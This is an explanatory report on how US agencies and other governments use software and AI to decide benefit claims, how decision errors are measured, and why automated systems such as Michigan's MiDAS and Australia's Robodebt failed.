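# What government use of AI in adjudication shows about AI-assisted oversight at scale

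## What is mass adjudication, and what do agencies use AI for?

Adjudication means deciding an individual case by applying legal rules to its facts, such as whether a laid-off cook qualifies for unemployment benefits or whether an invention deserves a patent. Courts do some of this work, but US government agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). Mass adjudication is adjudication in such volume that no one can closely review most of the decisions. Agencies have long struggled to do it quickly, accurately and consistently, and many now use software for part of the work. Some of that software only checks forms for blank entries, some reads whole case files, and some has decided cases with no person involved.

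### One claim from start to finish

A claim for unemployment insurance passes through most of the usual stages. Someone who has lost a job files an application with a state agency, explaining how and why the job ended. The agency notifies the former employer, who can add details or dispute the claim. An adjudicator, the official who decides the case, then determines whether the claimant earned enough during the period that counts and whether they lost the job through no fault of their own.

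An undisputed layoff may need little more than that. Where the two accounts conflict, the adjudicator starts fact-finding, which means questioning one or both sides to work out what happened. Magesh and colleagues, who shadowed adjudicators in Colorado, give the example of a claimant who mentions in passing that they resigned over worries about staffing and safety. The adjudicator has to establish whether those worries are a legally good reason to quit. The questioning can take weeks. Many of the Colorado adjudicators kept their own banks of questions in spreadsheets, then copied and edited questions for each case.

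The agency grants or denies the benefit and sends the parties a notice with the outcome, the reasons and how to appeal. On appeal, an administrative law judge, who works in the executive branch rather than the courts, holds a hearing. In a separate quality review, state and federal teams draw a random sample of decisions every quarter and check whether the adjudicator applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons. They can find an outcome error, where the agency wrongly granted or denied the benefit, or a procedural error, where the evidence-gathering, reasons or notice was defective but the outcome may not have been affected.

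Disability claims at the Social Security Administration (SSA) have more layers. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, describe four: a state office makes the initial decision, the claimant can ask for reconsideration, an administrative law judge can then hear the case afresh, and an Appeals Council reviews the judge's decision. Few claimants go on to federal court. The legal test has five steps. The adjudicator looks at whether the person is already doing substantial work, whether the impairment is severe and lasting, whether it matches one of roughly 200 listed conditions, whether the person can still do their past work, and whether they could do any other work that exists in significant numbers. A claimant whose condition matches the list wins without going through the last two steps. Those steps depend on a judgement about what the person can still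 do, which leaves far more room for disagreement. A successful claimant receives around $270,000 over a lifetime, plus Medicare coverage.

### Scale, delay and error

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) processed a record 3,111,399 disability compensation claims in fiscal year 2026, according to an agency announcement reported in AM 1180 Radio's *VA Processes Record Number Of Veterans Disability Claims In 2026*. The Social Security Administration (SSA) completed 2.36 million initial disability claims, 605,100 reconsiderations and 394,731 hearings in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027*. The Patent and Trademark Office handles over a million patent and trademark applications a year. The immigration courts completed nearly 974,000 cases in fiscal 2026, according to an October announcement by the Executive Office for Immigration Review, the Justice Department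 office that runs them (EOIR, 2026).

Volume on this scale leaves little time per case. SSA's *Workload and Outcome Measures* for fiscal 2025 reports that state disability offices completed 276 cases per year of full-time staff work, or slightly more than one per working day. The hearing offices, where the cases are harder, completed 83.

Claimants still wait months for a decision. In fiscal 2025, an initial disability decision took 226 days on average, a reconsideration 241 and a hearing 284, so a claimant who went through all three could expect to wait about two years. Initial decisions have since become faster, and SSA reported in *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) that the average wait in 2026 was 40 days shorter than in 2024. Earlier delays were worse, and Glaze and colleagues cite a federal audit which found that nearly 110,000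 applicants died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on appeal.

The error figures are also high, though they need careful reading. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimated error rate of 20 to 40 percent in the Department of Labor's workers' compensation system, and they describe 44 percent of food stamp (SNAP) denials as incorrect. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier essay by much the same team, instead reports that in nearly half of the 2022 SNAP denials, either the decision was wrong or the agency had not given proper notice. This is a weaker claim, because some of those households may have been ineligible but not properly notified.

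The outcome of a case can also depend on who decides it. A well-known 1978 study found wide disparities between Social Security judges that seemed to come from subjective factors, and Glaze and colleagues report that such disparities persist. Magesh and colleagues use the phrase "benefits roulette" for systems in which the outcome may depend more on the adjudicator than on the facts. Pressure on adjudicators is part of the explanation. When SSA's appellate office analysed why cases were sent back, it found that nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Adjudicators under pressure had developed shortcuts that skipped required steps in the analysis, and these usually still led to an acceptable result but occasionally did not. Because human adjudicators already make errors, an AI tool's error rate is hard to interpret without the human error rate on the same cases.

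### Five jobs for software

Martin and colleagues order the possible uses of AI in benefits work by how much they are likely to influence the outcome, from text recognition to fully automatic decisions. Within this range, agencies mostly use AI to sort cases, find evidence, summarise or draft text, flag likely errors, and decide cases.

Sorting changes the order in which adjudicators handle cases and leaves the decisions to them. For a limited time, SSA's appellate office used an algorithm to group pending appeals into small batches with similar characteristics, so that an adjudicator could research the relevant rules once and apply them to several cases. The same employees handled the same cases as before, and processing time and rework both appeared to fall.

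VA's Automated Decision Support tool finds evidence in a veteran's records and shows the claims processor which requirements that evidence satisfies. A VA official quoted in Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* gave the example of a Navy veteran whose eligibility depends on having served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas. The official told Congress that the tool makes no decisions and cannot deny a claim.

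Another VA tool helps claims processors complete a required memorandum on a veteran's possible exposure to toxic substances by filling in answers from existing records. By VA's own figures, reported in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026), the tool is 98.12 percent accurate, has been used on more than 181,000 forms and has saved 54,581 hours, or about 18 minutes a form. SSA plans to go further, using AI to summarize medical evidence and help draft decisions.

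SSA's Insight software checks decisions for roughly 30 quality issues and flags likely errors, but it doesn't propose a remedy. A judge's staff can run it on a draft decision before it is issued, and appeals staff can run it on decisions already issued.

Software can also decide cases. In 2013, Michigan introduced an automated system to identify fraud in unemployment claims, and it falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. End-to-end automation, in which software takes a case from application to decision with no person involved, can serve much less punitive purposes. SSA intends to automate the processing of some retirement and Medicare claims and to send technicians only the issues that need a person.

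### Rules, statistics and language models

Agencies use three kinds of software that fail in different ways, though news reports and official inventories tend to call all of it AI.

Rule-based automation applies conditions that people wrote in advance. For example, if a disability decision cites a regulation for claimants of a certain age, Insight can check the regulation against the date of birth in the case system. Such rules are possible only where policy is already precise. Years before Insight, members of the Appeals Council had mapped about 2,000 types of possible decision into a decision tree. A mistake in a rule is dangerous at scale because it repeats in every case that meets the condition, but anyone with access to the rule can read it and trace what happened.

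A statistical model learns its pattern from past cases. SSA built one of a simple type, a naive Bayes classifier, to estimate the chance that a pending case would end in an award. For a case with recorded characteristics $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a classifier of this type computes

$$P(\text{award} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \propto P(\text{award}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{award})$$

and does the same for the other outcomes. Past cases supply each term: how common awards are overall, and how often each characteristic appears among them. The method is "naive" because it treats the characteristics as independent of one another once the outcome is fixed. Two related facts, such as age and years of work, can therefore count twice.

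SSA's model marked about 10 percent of cases as likely awards, when the usual rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5 to 3 percent. This did little harm because staff used the scores only to move promising cases up the queue, and didn't show the scores to adjudicators, to avoid prejudicing the result. If the model had granted benefits itself, it would have done so at more than three times the human rate. Statistical models also lose accuracy over time, as new cases stop resembling the old ones.

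A language model reads and writes text. Magesh and colleagues built one for Colorado and tested it in a randomised trial. It suggests follow-up topics from the claim file, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift", and then drafts questions for the adjudicator to edit. Language models typically fail by writing a fluent sentence that is false, or a summary that omits the fact that decides the case. Magesh and colleagues cite a study of doctors' notes in which the AI versions were longer and often better, but were prone to factual errors and did not clearly save the doctors time. To catch such errors, the reader has to go back to the source, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

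Many products combine the three. Insight, for example, extracts findings from the text of a decision and then applies written rules and learned models to them.

### How much AI agencies use

US federal agencies must publicly list their AI uses every year, and they listed 3,611 in 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That article reports 105 percent growth over 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69 percent. They differ because Government Executive uses a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130. Some of the rise comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it began to list research uses, according to its spokeswoman in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Uses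 of generative AI, which includes language models, grew much faster. They rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 at 11 agencies, according to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) from GAO, Congress's audit office.

Benefit decisions make up a small part of the list. SSA reported 17 uses for service delivery and benefits processing. VA reported 367 uses, including 28 for benefits processing, most of them not yet deployed. Across the government, nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status were at the pilot stage or earlier.

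In other ways, the list understates AI use. It leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and it covers only federal bodies, so a tool that a state unemployment office buys does not appear. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), also lets agencies certify many off-the-shelf products without describing each use, so an adjudicator's daily reliance on a general chatbot may have no entry of its own.

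Agencies must individually list any use they class as high-impact, meaning that the AI output is the "principal basis" for a consequential decision. They listed 445 such uses in 2025, 215 of them at VA. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the definition is extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, thought it would be easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. This matters for adjudication because a tool that gathers the evidence or drafts the reasons rarely counts as the principal basis for a decision, yet it can determine what the adjudicator reads. Agencies also omitted some of the required risk information for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses they had deployed.

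### Two senses of oversight

With Automated Decision Support, the claims processor checks the tool's work. The processor sees what it has found, can look for missing records, and makes the decision. Insight, by contrast, helps check people's work. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has recommended that agencies with large caseloads consider AI for this purpose. Staff are also meant to check Insight's alerts, and a reminder in its interface tells them to treat each one as a starting point for their own analysis.

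Staffing limits how widely agencies can use the first kind. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that in October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after budget cuts. He was talking about IT work, where he would let software agents run alone only with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring, and an official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event favoured keeping people involved. But caseworkers face the same staffing limits. Martin and colleagues suggest a less labour-intensive arrangement, a "human alongside the loop", in which people regularly examine a random sample of the software's outputs. Sampling can reveal a pattern of error, but it doesn't help a claimant whose case falls outside the sample.

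Developers of AI systems have a similar problem of volume. They increasingly want AI assistants to help people supervise work that is too large or too difficult to check unaided, which is called scalable oversight. Agencies have been trying versions of this for years, on millions of real decisions with high stakes for the people concerned. They also keep written records, which are sometimes examined by appeal judges, congressional auditors, and inspectors general (the independent auditors inside federal agencies). Few laboratory studies of human oversight have anything comparable. The scrutiny is limited, however. Claimants appeal only about 3 percent of VA's benefit decisions to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, and as of 2022 SSA had done few formal evaluations of whether Insight made decisions more accurate.

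## How is a wrong decision detected and counted?

Agencies have several ways to estimate how often they decide cases wrongly, and the estimates can differ widely. The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears veterans' challenges to VA's benefit decisions. In fiscal 2022 it reported that 91.9 percent of its decisions under the current appeals law contained no error. Yet the court that reviews the Board's work was sending back about 80 percent of the decisions that veterans appealed. Curda (2023) gave Congress both figures on behalf of GAO in *VA Disability Benefits*. The figures differ because the Board and the court count different errors in different sets of cases.

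### What the four usual measures count

An adjudicator makes an outcome error by denying a benefit to someone who qualifies (a wrongful denial) or granting it to someone who doesn't (a wrongful grant). An adjudicator can also make a procedural error, such as failing to explain why a doctor's letter was given no weight, whether or not the outcome is right.

Quality review can cover grants as well as denials, and it includes cases that nobody appealed. Its weakness is that the agency decides what counts as an error. Reviewers who work only from the file may also miss evidence that the adjudicator never collected.

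The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions overturned by a higher body that took no part in the original decision. It leaves out decisions that nobody appeals. Claimants have no reason to appeal a full grant, so the rate shows little about wrongful grants, except in programs such as unemployment insurance, where an employer can object. Some published figures also include remands, which send a case back for a new decision, often because the reasons given were inadequate. The claimant may then lose again.

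Improper payment figures cover payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, including underpayments. A sample of payments will not include people whom the agency wrongly denied, because they received no payment. An agency that watched only this figure could improve it by denying more claims. The food stamp program reviews denials in a separate sample.

In an outside audit, an inspector general or GAO re-examines a set of decisions, as auditors have done with automated veterans' claims, or checks how the agency produced its statistics. Auditors can reject the agency's definition of an error. But audits are infrequent and slow (GAO's work on the Board took 16 months), and they depend on the agency's records. Curda reports that GAO could not verify the Board's accuracy rate for two of the four years it examined because the Board had lost the underlying data. One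 official calculated the rate, and nobody checked it.

### From appeals to an error rate

We can learn little from a reversal rate alone, as Medicare Advantage shows. In this program, private insurers provide Medicare coverage and require doctors to get approval before some treatments. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers received nearly 53 million requests for approval in 2024 and denied 4.1 million in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

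About 80 percent of the appealed denials were reversed, but the error rate across all denials could be anywhere from 9.3 to 97.8 percent, because most denials are never appealed. Out of 1,000 denials at these rates, patients appeal 115, and the insurer reverses 93 and upholds 22. Nobody re-examines the other 885. If all 885 were correct, 93 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, or 9.3 percent. If all 885 were wrong, the total is 978, or 97.8 percent.

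More generally, let $a$ be the share of denials that people appeal, $r$ the share of those appeals that succeed, and $w$ the share of all denials that are wrong. If every appeal produces the right answer, then

$$ar \;\le\; w \;\le\; ar + (1-a).$$

The width of this range is $1-a$, the share of denials that nobody appealed, whatever the reversal rate. At the insurer Kaiser, patients appealed 1.6 percent of denials in 2024 and won 51 percent of those appeals, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.8 to 99.2 percent.

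Arguments about who appeals don't settle where in the range the true figure falls. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would mean the remaining denials were correct more often than the appealed ones. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. Even the lower limit of 9.3 percent depends on what counts as "wrong". KFF points out that a successful appeal may only mean that the first request lacked a required document. In that case the patient was entitled to the treatment, but the insurer may have handled the original request correctly.

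KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67 percent of appealed denials in 2025. That figure covers only non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers, while the 2024 figure covers all insurers and both urgent and non-urgent requests, so the lower rate doesn't establish that appeals became harder to win. The new reporting rules also don't require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so the calculation above is no longer possible from those reports.

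Reversal rates also depend on how the appeal system works. In 2025, insurers overturned 47 percent of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in the Affordable Care Act marketplace, both well below the rate in Medicare Advantage. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two programs. The health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic review may lead insurers to look harder at their denials on the first appeal. A high reversal rate can therefore partly reflect a good appeal process.

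Denial rates have a similar problem with the denominator. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of requests and Elevance 4.2 percent. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and Elevance 3.0, so each issued about 13 denials per 100 members. An insurer can lower its denial rate by requiring approval for additional routine treatments that it nearly always allows.

### How many cases must a reviewer read?

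A random sample of the unappealed denials would narrow the range quickly. Suppose a reviewer read 100 of the 885 and found 20 wrong. The best estimate for all 1,000 denials would be 27 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 20 to 35 percent. The estimate would still be imprecise, but the range would be much narrower than 9 to 98 percent.

Small samples are much less useful for establishing that a system rarely makes mistakes. If an agency decides 2 percent of its cases wrongly, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains no error at all is

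$$0.98^{60} \approx 0.30.$$

So in almost a third of such reviews, the reviewer would find nothing wrong, even though a program with a million decisions a year would have 20,000 wrong ones. The reviewer would need to check 149 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error. The size of the caseload makes almost no difference to this number, provided that the sample is random and much smaller than the caseload.

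Estimating the error rate takes more reading than spotting a single error. Curda reports that the Board sampled about 300 drafts a month, split between cases under the old and new appeals laws. It aimed for a margin of error of five percentage points each month and about 1.5 points over a year. In fiscal 2022 its reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the new law. From this, GAO projected that between 1,620 and 2,220 of the year's 23,529 decisions under that law may have contained an error, though judges may have corrected some of the errors before the decisions went out.

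Even this sample could miss a narrow fault. If a mistaken software rule affected one claim in 500, only three or four of the 1,779 drafts would probably contain the error, and a reviewer might not notice that they had anything in common. A larger sample wouldn't help with errors that reviewers don't count.

### The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board's quality review program provided an unusually good test of whether checking decisions improves them. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examines nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. David Ames, one of its four authors, had run the Board's quality review office. During those years the Board randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of judges' draft opinions for review by a team of full-time staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who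 could then correct the draft before the Board issued it. The Board's stated aims were to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of cases the court sent back.

The attorneys read a random selection of drafts, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases were alike on average, including in their difficulty and the judges who decided them. If review improved the decisions, veterans should have appealed the reviewed ones less often, or the court should have sent fewer of them back. Ho and colleagues found no appreciable effect on either. The large number of cases made the estimates precise, so this is much stronger evidence than a null result from a small study.

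Judges may have written all their opinions more carefully because the attorneys might read any of them. The comparison would miss this effect, because it would improve both groups equally and leave the difference between them at zero. But given how often the court found fault with the Board's work, there is little sign of a large benefit.

*When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), helps to explain the result. It compares the Board's reviewers with the court on the same decisions and reports that the reviewers identified defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate. When the reviewers had passed a decision as free of error and the veteran appealed, the court still reversed it or sent it back about three-quarters of the time. Review this lenient could hardly have had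 much effect, because at the published accuracy of 94 percent, the reviewers would have asked for changes in only about six of every hundred drafts.

### Why the published accuracy stayed high

*Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (Stanford News, 2019) says the Board reported an accuracy rate between 91 and 95 percent for more than a decade. The reported rate hardly changed even when the workload did. The Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 62 percent more in 2018, for a total of 85,288, and it reported 94 percent accuracy for 2018. Its judges each decided 25 to 30 cases a week, and a typical case had thousands of pages of exhibits.

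Part of the explanation is that the Board changed which errors it counted. In 2001 it still counted errors of format, and its accuracy rate was 87 percent. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) argued that the Board was understating its accuracy, and calculated that excluding format errors would have raised the rate to 92 percent. GAO reported that by 2005 the Board had stopped counting errors that could not lead the court to reverse a decision or send it back. There was a good case for the change, since a misplaced heading doesn't harm a veteran. But it could raise the published rate by five points even if the decisions did not improve.

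The remaining definition was also narrow. When GAO examined the program in 2022 and 2023, officials said reviewers had to respect the judges' discretion, so they looked only for "undebatable" errors. A majority of the reviewing attorneys and their chief had to agree that something was an error before raising it with the judge. The court applies a more demanding test, which is whether the Board adequately explained its findings. A weak explanation is usually debatable, so it could pass the Board's review and fail the court's.

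The Board also had a reason to keep the definition narrow, because every error that the reviewers recorded lowered the accuracy rate it presented to Congress. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the program's failure to reduce remands was "likely by design", because meeting the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, go further and argue that the Board used the program to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. This is an inference about motive, partly from a former insider, and is less certain than the experimental result. But VA's own general counsel had already questioned the accuracy rate in 2010 because the court was sending back so many cases, and in 2017 about 100 of the Board's staff attorneys sent congressional committees a statement of lost confidence.

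### The Board's reply and later changes

In its response to GAO, printed with Curda's testimony, the Board argued that remands are a poor measure of its judges' work. The court reverses only one or two dozen Board decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. Most remands happen because VA's lawyers and the veteran's representative agreed to them, without a judge of the court examining the case. The usual ground is that the Board gave inadequate reasons, a ground the Board called subjective. It added that veterans leave more than 92 percent of its decisions unappealed.

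The Board is right that a remand does not prove that the outcome was wrong. About three-quarters of the recorded reasons for remand concerned the adequacy of the Board's explanation, which makes them procedural errors. The remand rate alone also doesn't contradict the Board's accuracy rate of 92 percent, because so few decisions are appealed. If veterans appeal 8 percent of decisions and the court sends back 80 percent of those, the formula from the Medicare example puts the share of all decisions that the court would fault anywhere between 6 and 98 percent. There is stronger evidence against the Board's figure in the decisions that both its reviewers and the court examined, where the court found six times as many defects in the reasoning as the reviewers did. Court officials also told GAO that even agreed remands generally involve an acknowledgement that VA made an error or that the case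 needs more information.

The Board has since changed how it calculates and uses the figure. The follow-up notes to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) describe a written procedure from December 2024 that requires an official in the budget office to certify the calculation and the Board to store the underlying data securely. The Board now calls the result a "quality assurance rate" instead of an accuracy rate. Judges who receive an error memorandum now have ten days to say whether they will correct the draft. Previously, the Board did not track whether judges made the corrections. Officials say that most judges agree to them.

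The notes contain no record of a change in what counts as an error. As of March 2025, the Board had not fully carried out GAO's recommendation to study the causes of its most common errors and remands. It had rejected GAO's recommendation to study how consistently its judges decide, because it considered such a study a threat to their independence. In data up to fiscal 2025, the court was still returning about 80 percent of the Board decisions it reviewed, according to CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, an analysis by a former Board judge at a law firm that represents veterans.

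### When there is no answer key

All four measures compare a decision with somebody's later judgement. In many cases nothing better exists, because there is no independently known right answer, which researchers call ground truth. Unlike a date of birth, whether a person with chronic back pain could hold down a desk job often has no such answer. GAO noted in 2002 that VA itself accepted that equally competent adjudicators could reach different decisions on the same evidence.

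Glaze and colleagues describe the same difficulty at Social Security, where the medical evidence and many policies are open to interpretation. Reviewers there often asked only whether the final outcome was legally acceptable. Remand rates didn't solve the problem, because they vary with the reviewer. The agency's appellate office charted the reasons federal district courts gave for sending cases back and showed judges how much the courts differed. The office also defined a good decision more specifically, as one that is factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and compliant with policy. Reviewers can check these qualities more consistently than they can judge whether an outcome was right, but even when a decision has all four, another careful adjudicator might have decided the case differently.

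A reviewer's mistakes can also make a good adjudicator look bad. Suppose that right answers exist, that an adjudicator gets 5 percent of grant-or-deny decisions wrong, and that the reviewer gets 10 percent wrong, independently of the adjudicator. They will disagree in 14 percent of cases, almost three times the adjudicator's true error rate, and the reviewer will be wrong in about two-thirds of those disagreements. Shared mistakes instead make the measured error rate too low. If both learned the same misreading of a regulation, they will agree on the wrong answer and the reviewer will record no error.

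### Comparing a tool with people

All these problems also affect an AI tool's error rate. If an agency scored a drafting tool by the Board's "undebatable" standard and its judges by the court's remand rate, the tool would look far better than the judges even if it wrote the same decisions. A fair comparison uses the same definition of error and the same reviewers, who ideally don't know which decisions involved the tool.

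The working conditions have to match as well. It is cheaper to compare a tool's output with old case files than to have people do the same cases again, but adjudicators produced the old files under the pressure of a full caseload. People in a trial may have more time, and they know that someone will read their work closely. Let $Q$ stand for the average quality of the work:

$$Q_{\text{tool}} - Q_{\text{past}} = (Q_{\text{tool}} - Q_{\text{unaided}}) + (Q_{\text{unaided}} - Q_{\text{past}})$$

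Here $Q_{\text{unaided}}$ is the quality of work by people in the same trial without the tool. If old files score 60 out of 100 and both groups in the trial score 75, the tool appears to add 15 points when compared with the old files, but it adds nothing. Magesh and colleagues found in Colorado that AI-assisted work was better than the historical files but no better than the work of unaided adjudicators in the same trial. Without the unaided group, the results would have seemed to support buying the tool.

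## Why did automated benefit systems in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands fail?

After a scandal over its unemployment software, Michigan re-examined nearly 63,000 fraud findings, rather than the small sample a quality review would cover. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised false debts against welfare recipients, and the Dutch childcare benefits affair both led to official inquiries with access to internal documents. Michigan and Australia used simple rule-based automation, although people often describe all three cases as failures of AI. The Dutch tax authority used a statistical model, but much of the harm there had other causes.

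### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) for benefit claims in October 2013. When the software found a possible conflict between a claim and other records, such as the wages an employer had reported, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. It then applied logic trees, fixed sequences of if-then conditions. Certain answers, or no answer, led to a fraud finding, as a federal appeals court explained in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, published by FindLaw.

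Many claimants never saw the questionnaire. According to their complaint, as summarised in a 2019 appeals opinion on vLex, they had ten days to reply, and the questionnaires went to online accounts that many no longer used. Government Technology reports that the software reviewed claims dating back to 2007, so some of these people had stopped receiving benefits years earlier.

The wage records could also mislead. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but eligibility depends on what someone earned each week, so the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Suppose a cook earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, lost the job, and then claimed benefits. The agency's method would assign the cook $500 for each of the 13 weeks, so the cook would seem to have been working while claiming to be unemployed.

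The agency deliberately took its staff out of these decisions. CSG, a consulting firm, helped it write the software's specification, which required the software to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. A finding became final if the claimant did not protest within 30 days. The state could then demand the benefits back, add a penalty of up to four times their value, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

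A first review in 2016 found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 fraud findings it covered, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The widely quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from this review. The full review found a somewhat lower rate. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency reported that it had reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and 44 percent of another 22,589 that the software had referred to an investigator. By the agency's own count, about 44,000 fraud findings were wrong.

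The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. If so, many of these people owed some money, and the error was to treat a mistake or an unanswered questionnaire as deliberate deception. That error was still very costly for claimants, because the penalty depended on the finding of fraud. Appeals alone would have revealed few of these errors, since claimants had appealed only about 7 percent of the fraud findings.

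The gap between 85 and 44 percent is not a reliable measure of the benefit of human review, because the investigators handled different cases and had the same flawed wage data as the software. Partway through the review, the agency published the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Wage averaging accounted for 72 percent of those reversals, and an investigator who accepts averaged wages as evidence will repeat the software's mistake.

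The agency had several warnings. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", though the District Court could not tell which director had received it. CSG advised the agency to make clear on the questionnaire that it concerned fraud and to state the amount at stake, and the agency did neither. It did adopt another of CSG's recommendations, which was to spread earnings when neither the employer nor the claimant had supplied usable figures. (The court was deciding whether the case could go to trial, so it read disputed evidence in the claimants' favour.)

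Local journalists and the state's Auditor General brought the problem to public attention. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes the station's year of reports on the system's flaws. The agency switched off automated fraud findings in August 2015, after its own staff reported that the software was finding fraud too often. The next month, the US Department of Labor wrote that an automated system may not decide fraud, but the agency's director still disputed that any rule forbade it.

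Compensation took much longer. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that claimants could sue the state for violating their right to due process and seek damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). A state court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, and the claimants' law firm, Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, says that more than 3,000 people can share in it. The agency had reviewed cases against 49,910 people and separately promised refunds of more than $20.8 million. In the federal case, the appeals court ruled in 2023 that Geskey and a former director were immune from the remaining claims.

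MiDAS stayed in use for other work. When the settlement was approved, the agency expected a replacement to be fully working in 2025. MICPA's *Michigan UIA Plans MiUI Phase Two Launch for Nov. 9* (2026) gives November 2026 as the planned date for moving benefit claims to the new system, more than 11 years after the automated fraud findings stopped.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services made the same averaging error on a much larger scale. From about July 2015 to November 2019, it spread people's income from tax records evenly over time and compared the result with the income they had reported when they claimed benefits. It divided a year's income by 26 to get a figure for each fortnight, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*.

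This can create a debt for someone who reported everything correctly. Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, or A$26,000 in total. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100:

$$\text{benefit} = \max\bigl(0,\; 500 - 0.5 \times \max(0,\ \text{income} - 100)\bigr)$$

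The worker claims only in the 13 fortnights without work, truthfully reports no income, and correctly receives A$500 each time. But averaging A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, at which the benefit would be only A$50. The calculation shows an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, for a total debt of A$5,850, when the worker owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

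The department had used averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances and often when the recipient agreed that the figure matched their real income. According to a passage from the Royal Commission's report, reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, the department now averaged income automatically unless the recipient supplied other information that it accepted. Compliance officers had previously been involved, but the new process was to run mostly online, and the predicted savings depended on reducing the officers' role. Recipients had to explain discrepancies that the department had created, sometimes for income going back to 2010.

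The most recent official account is the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government deducted money from later benefits, seized tax refunds, and took money from bank accounts. The court also refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

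In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply with it. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later said that no legislation was required and did not mention averaging. It also falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Once the scheme was running, a tribunal that heard benefit appeals repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for debts, but the department kept using it.

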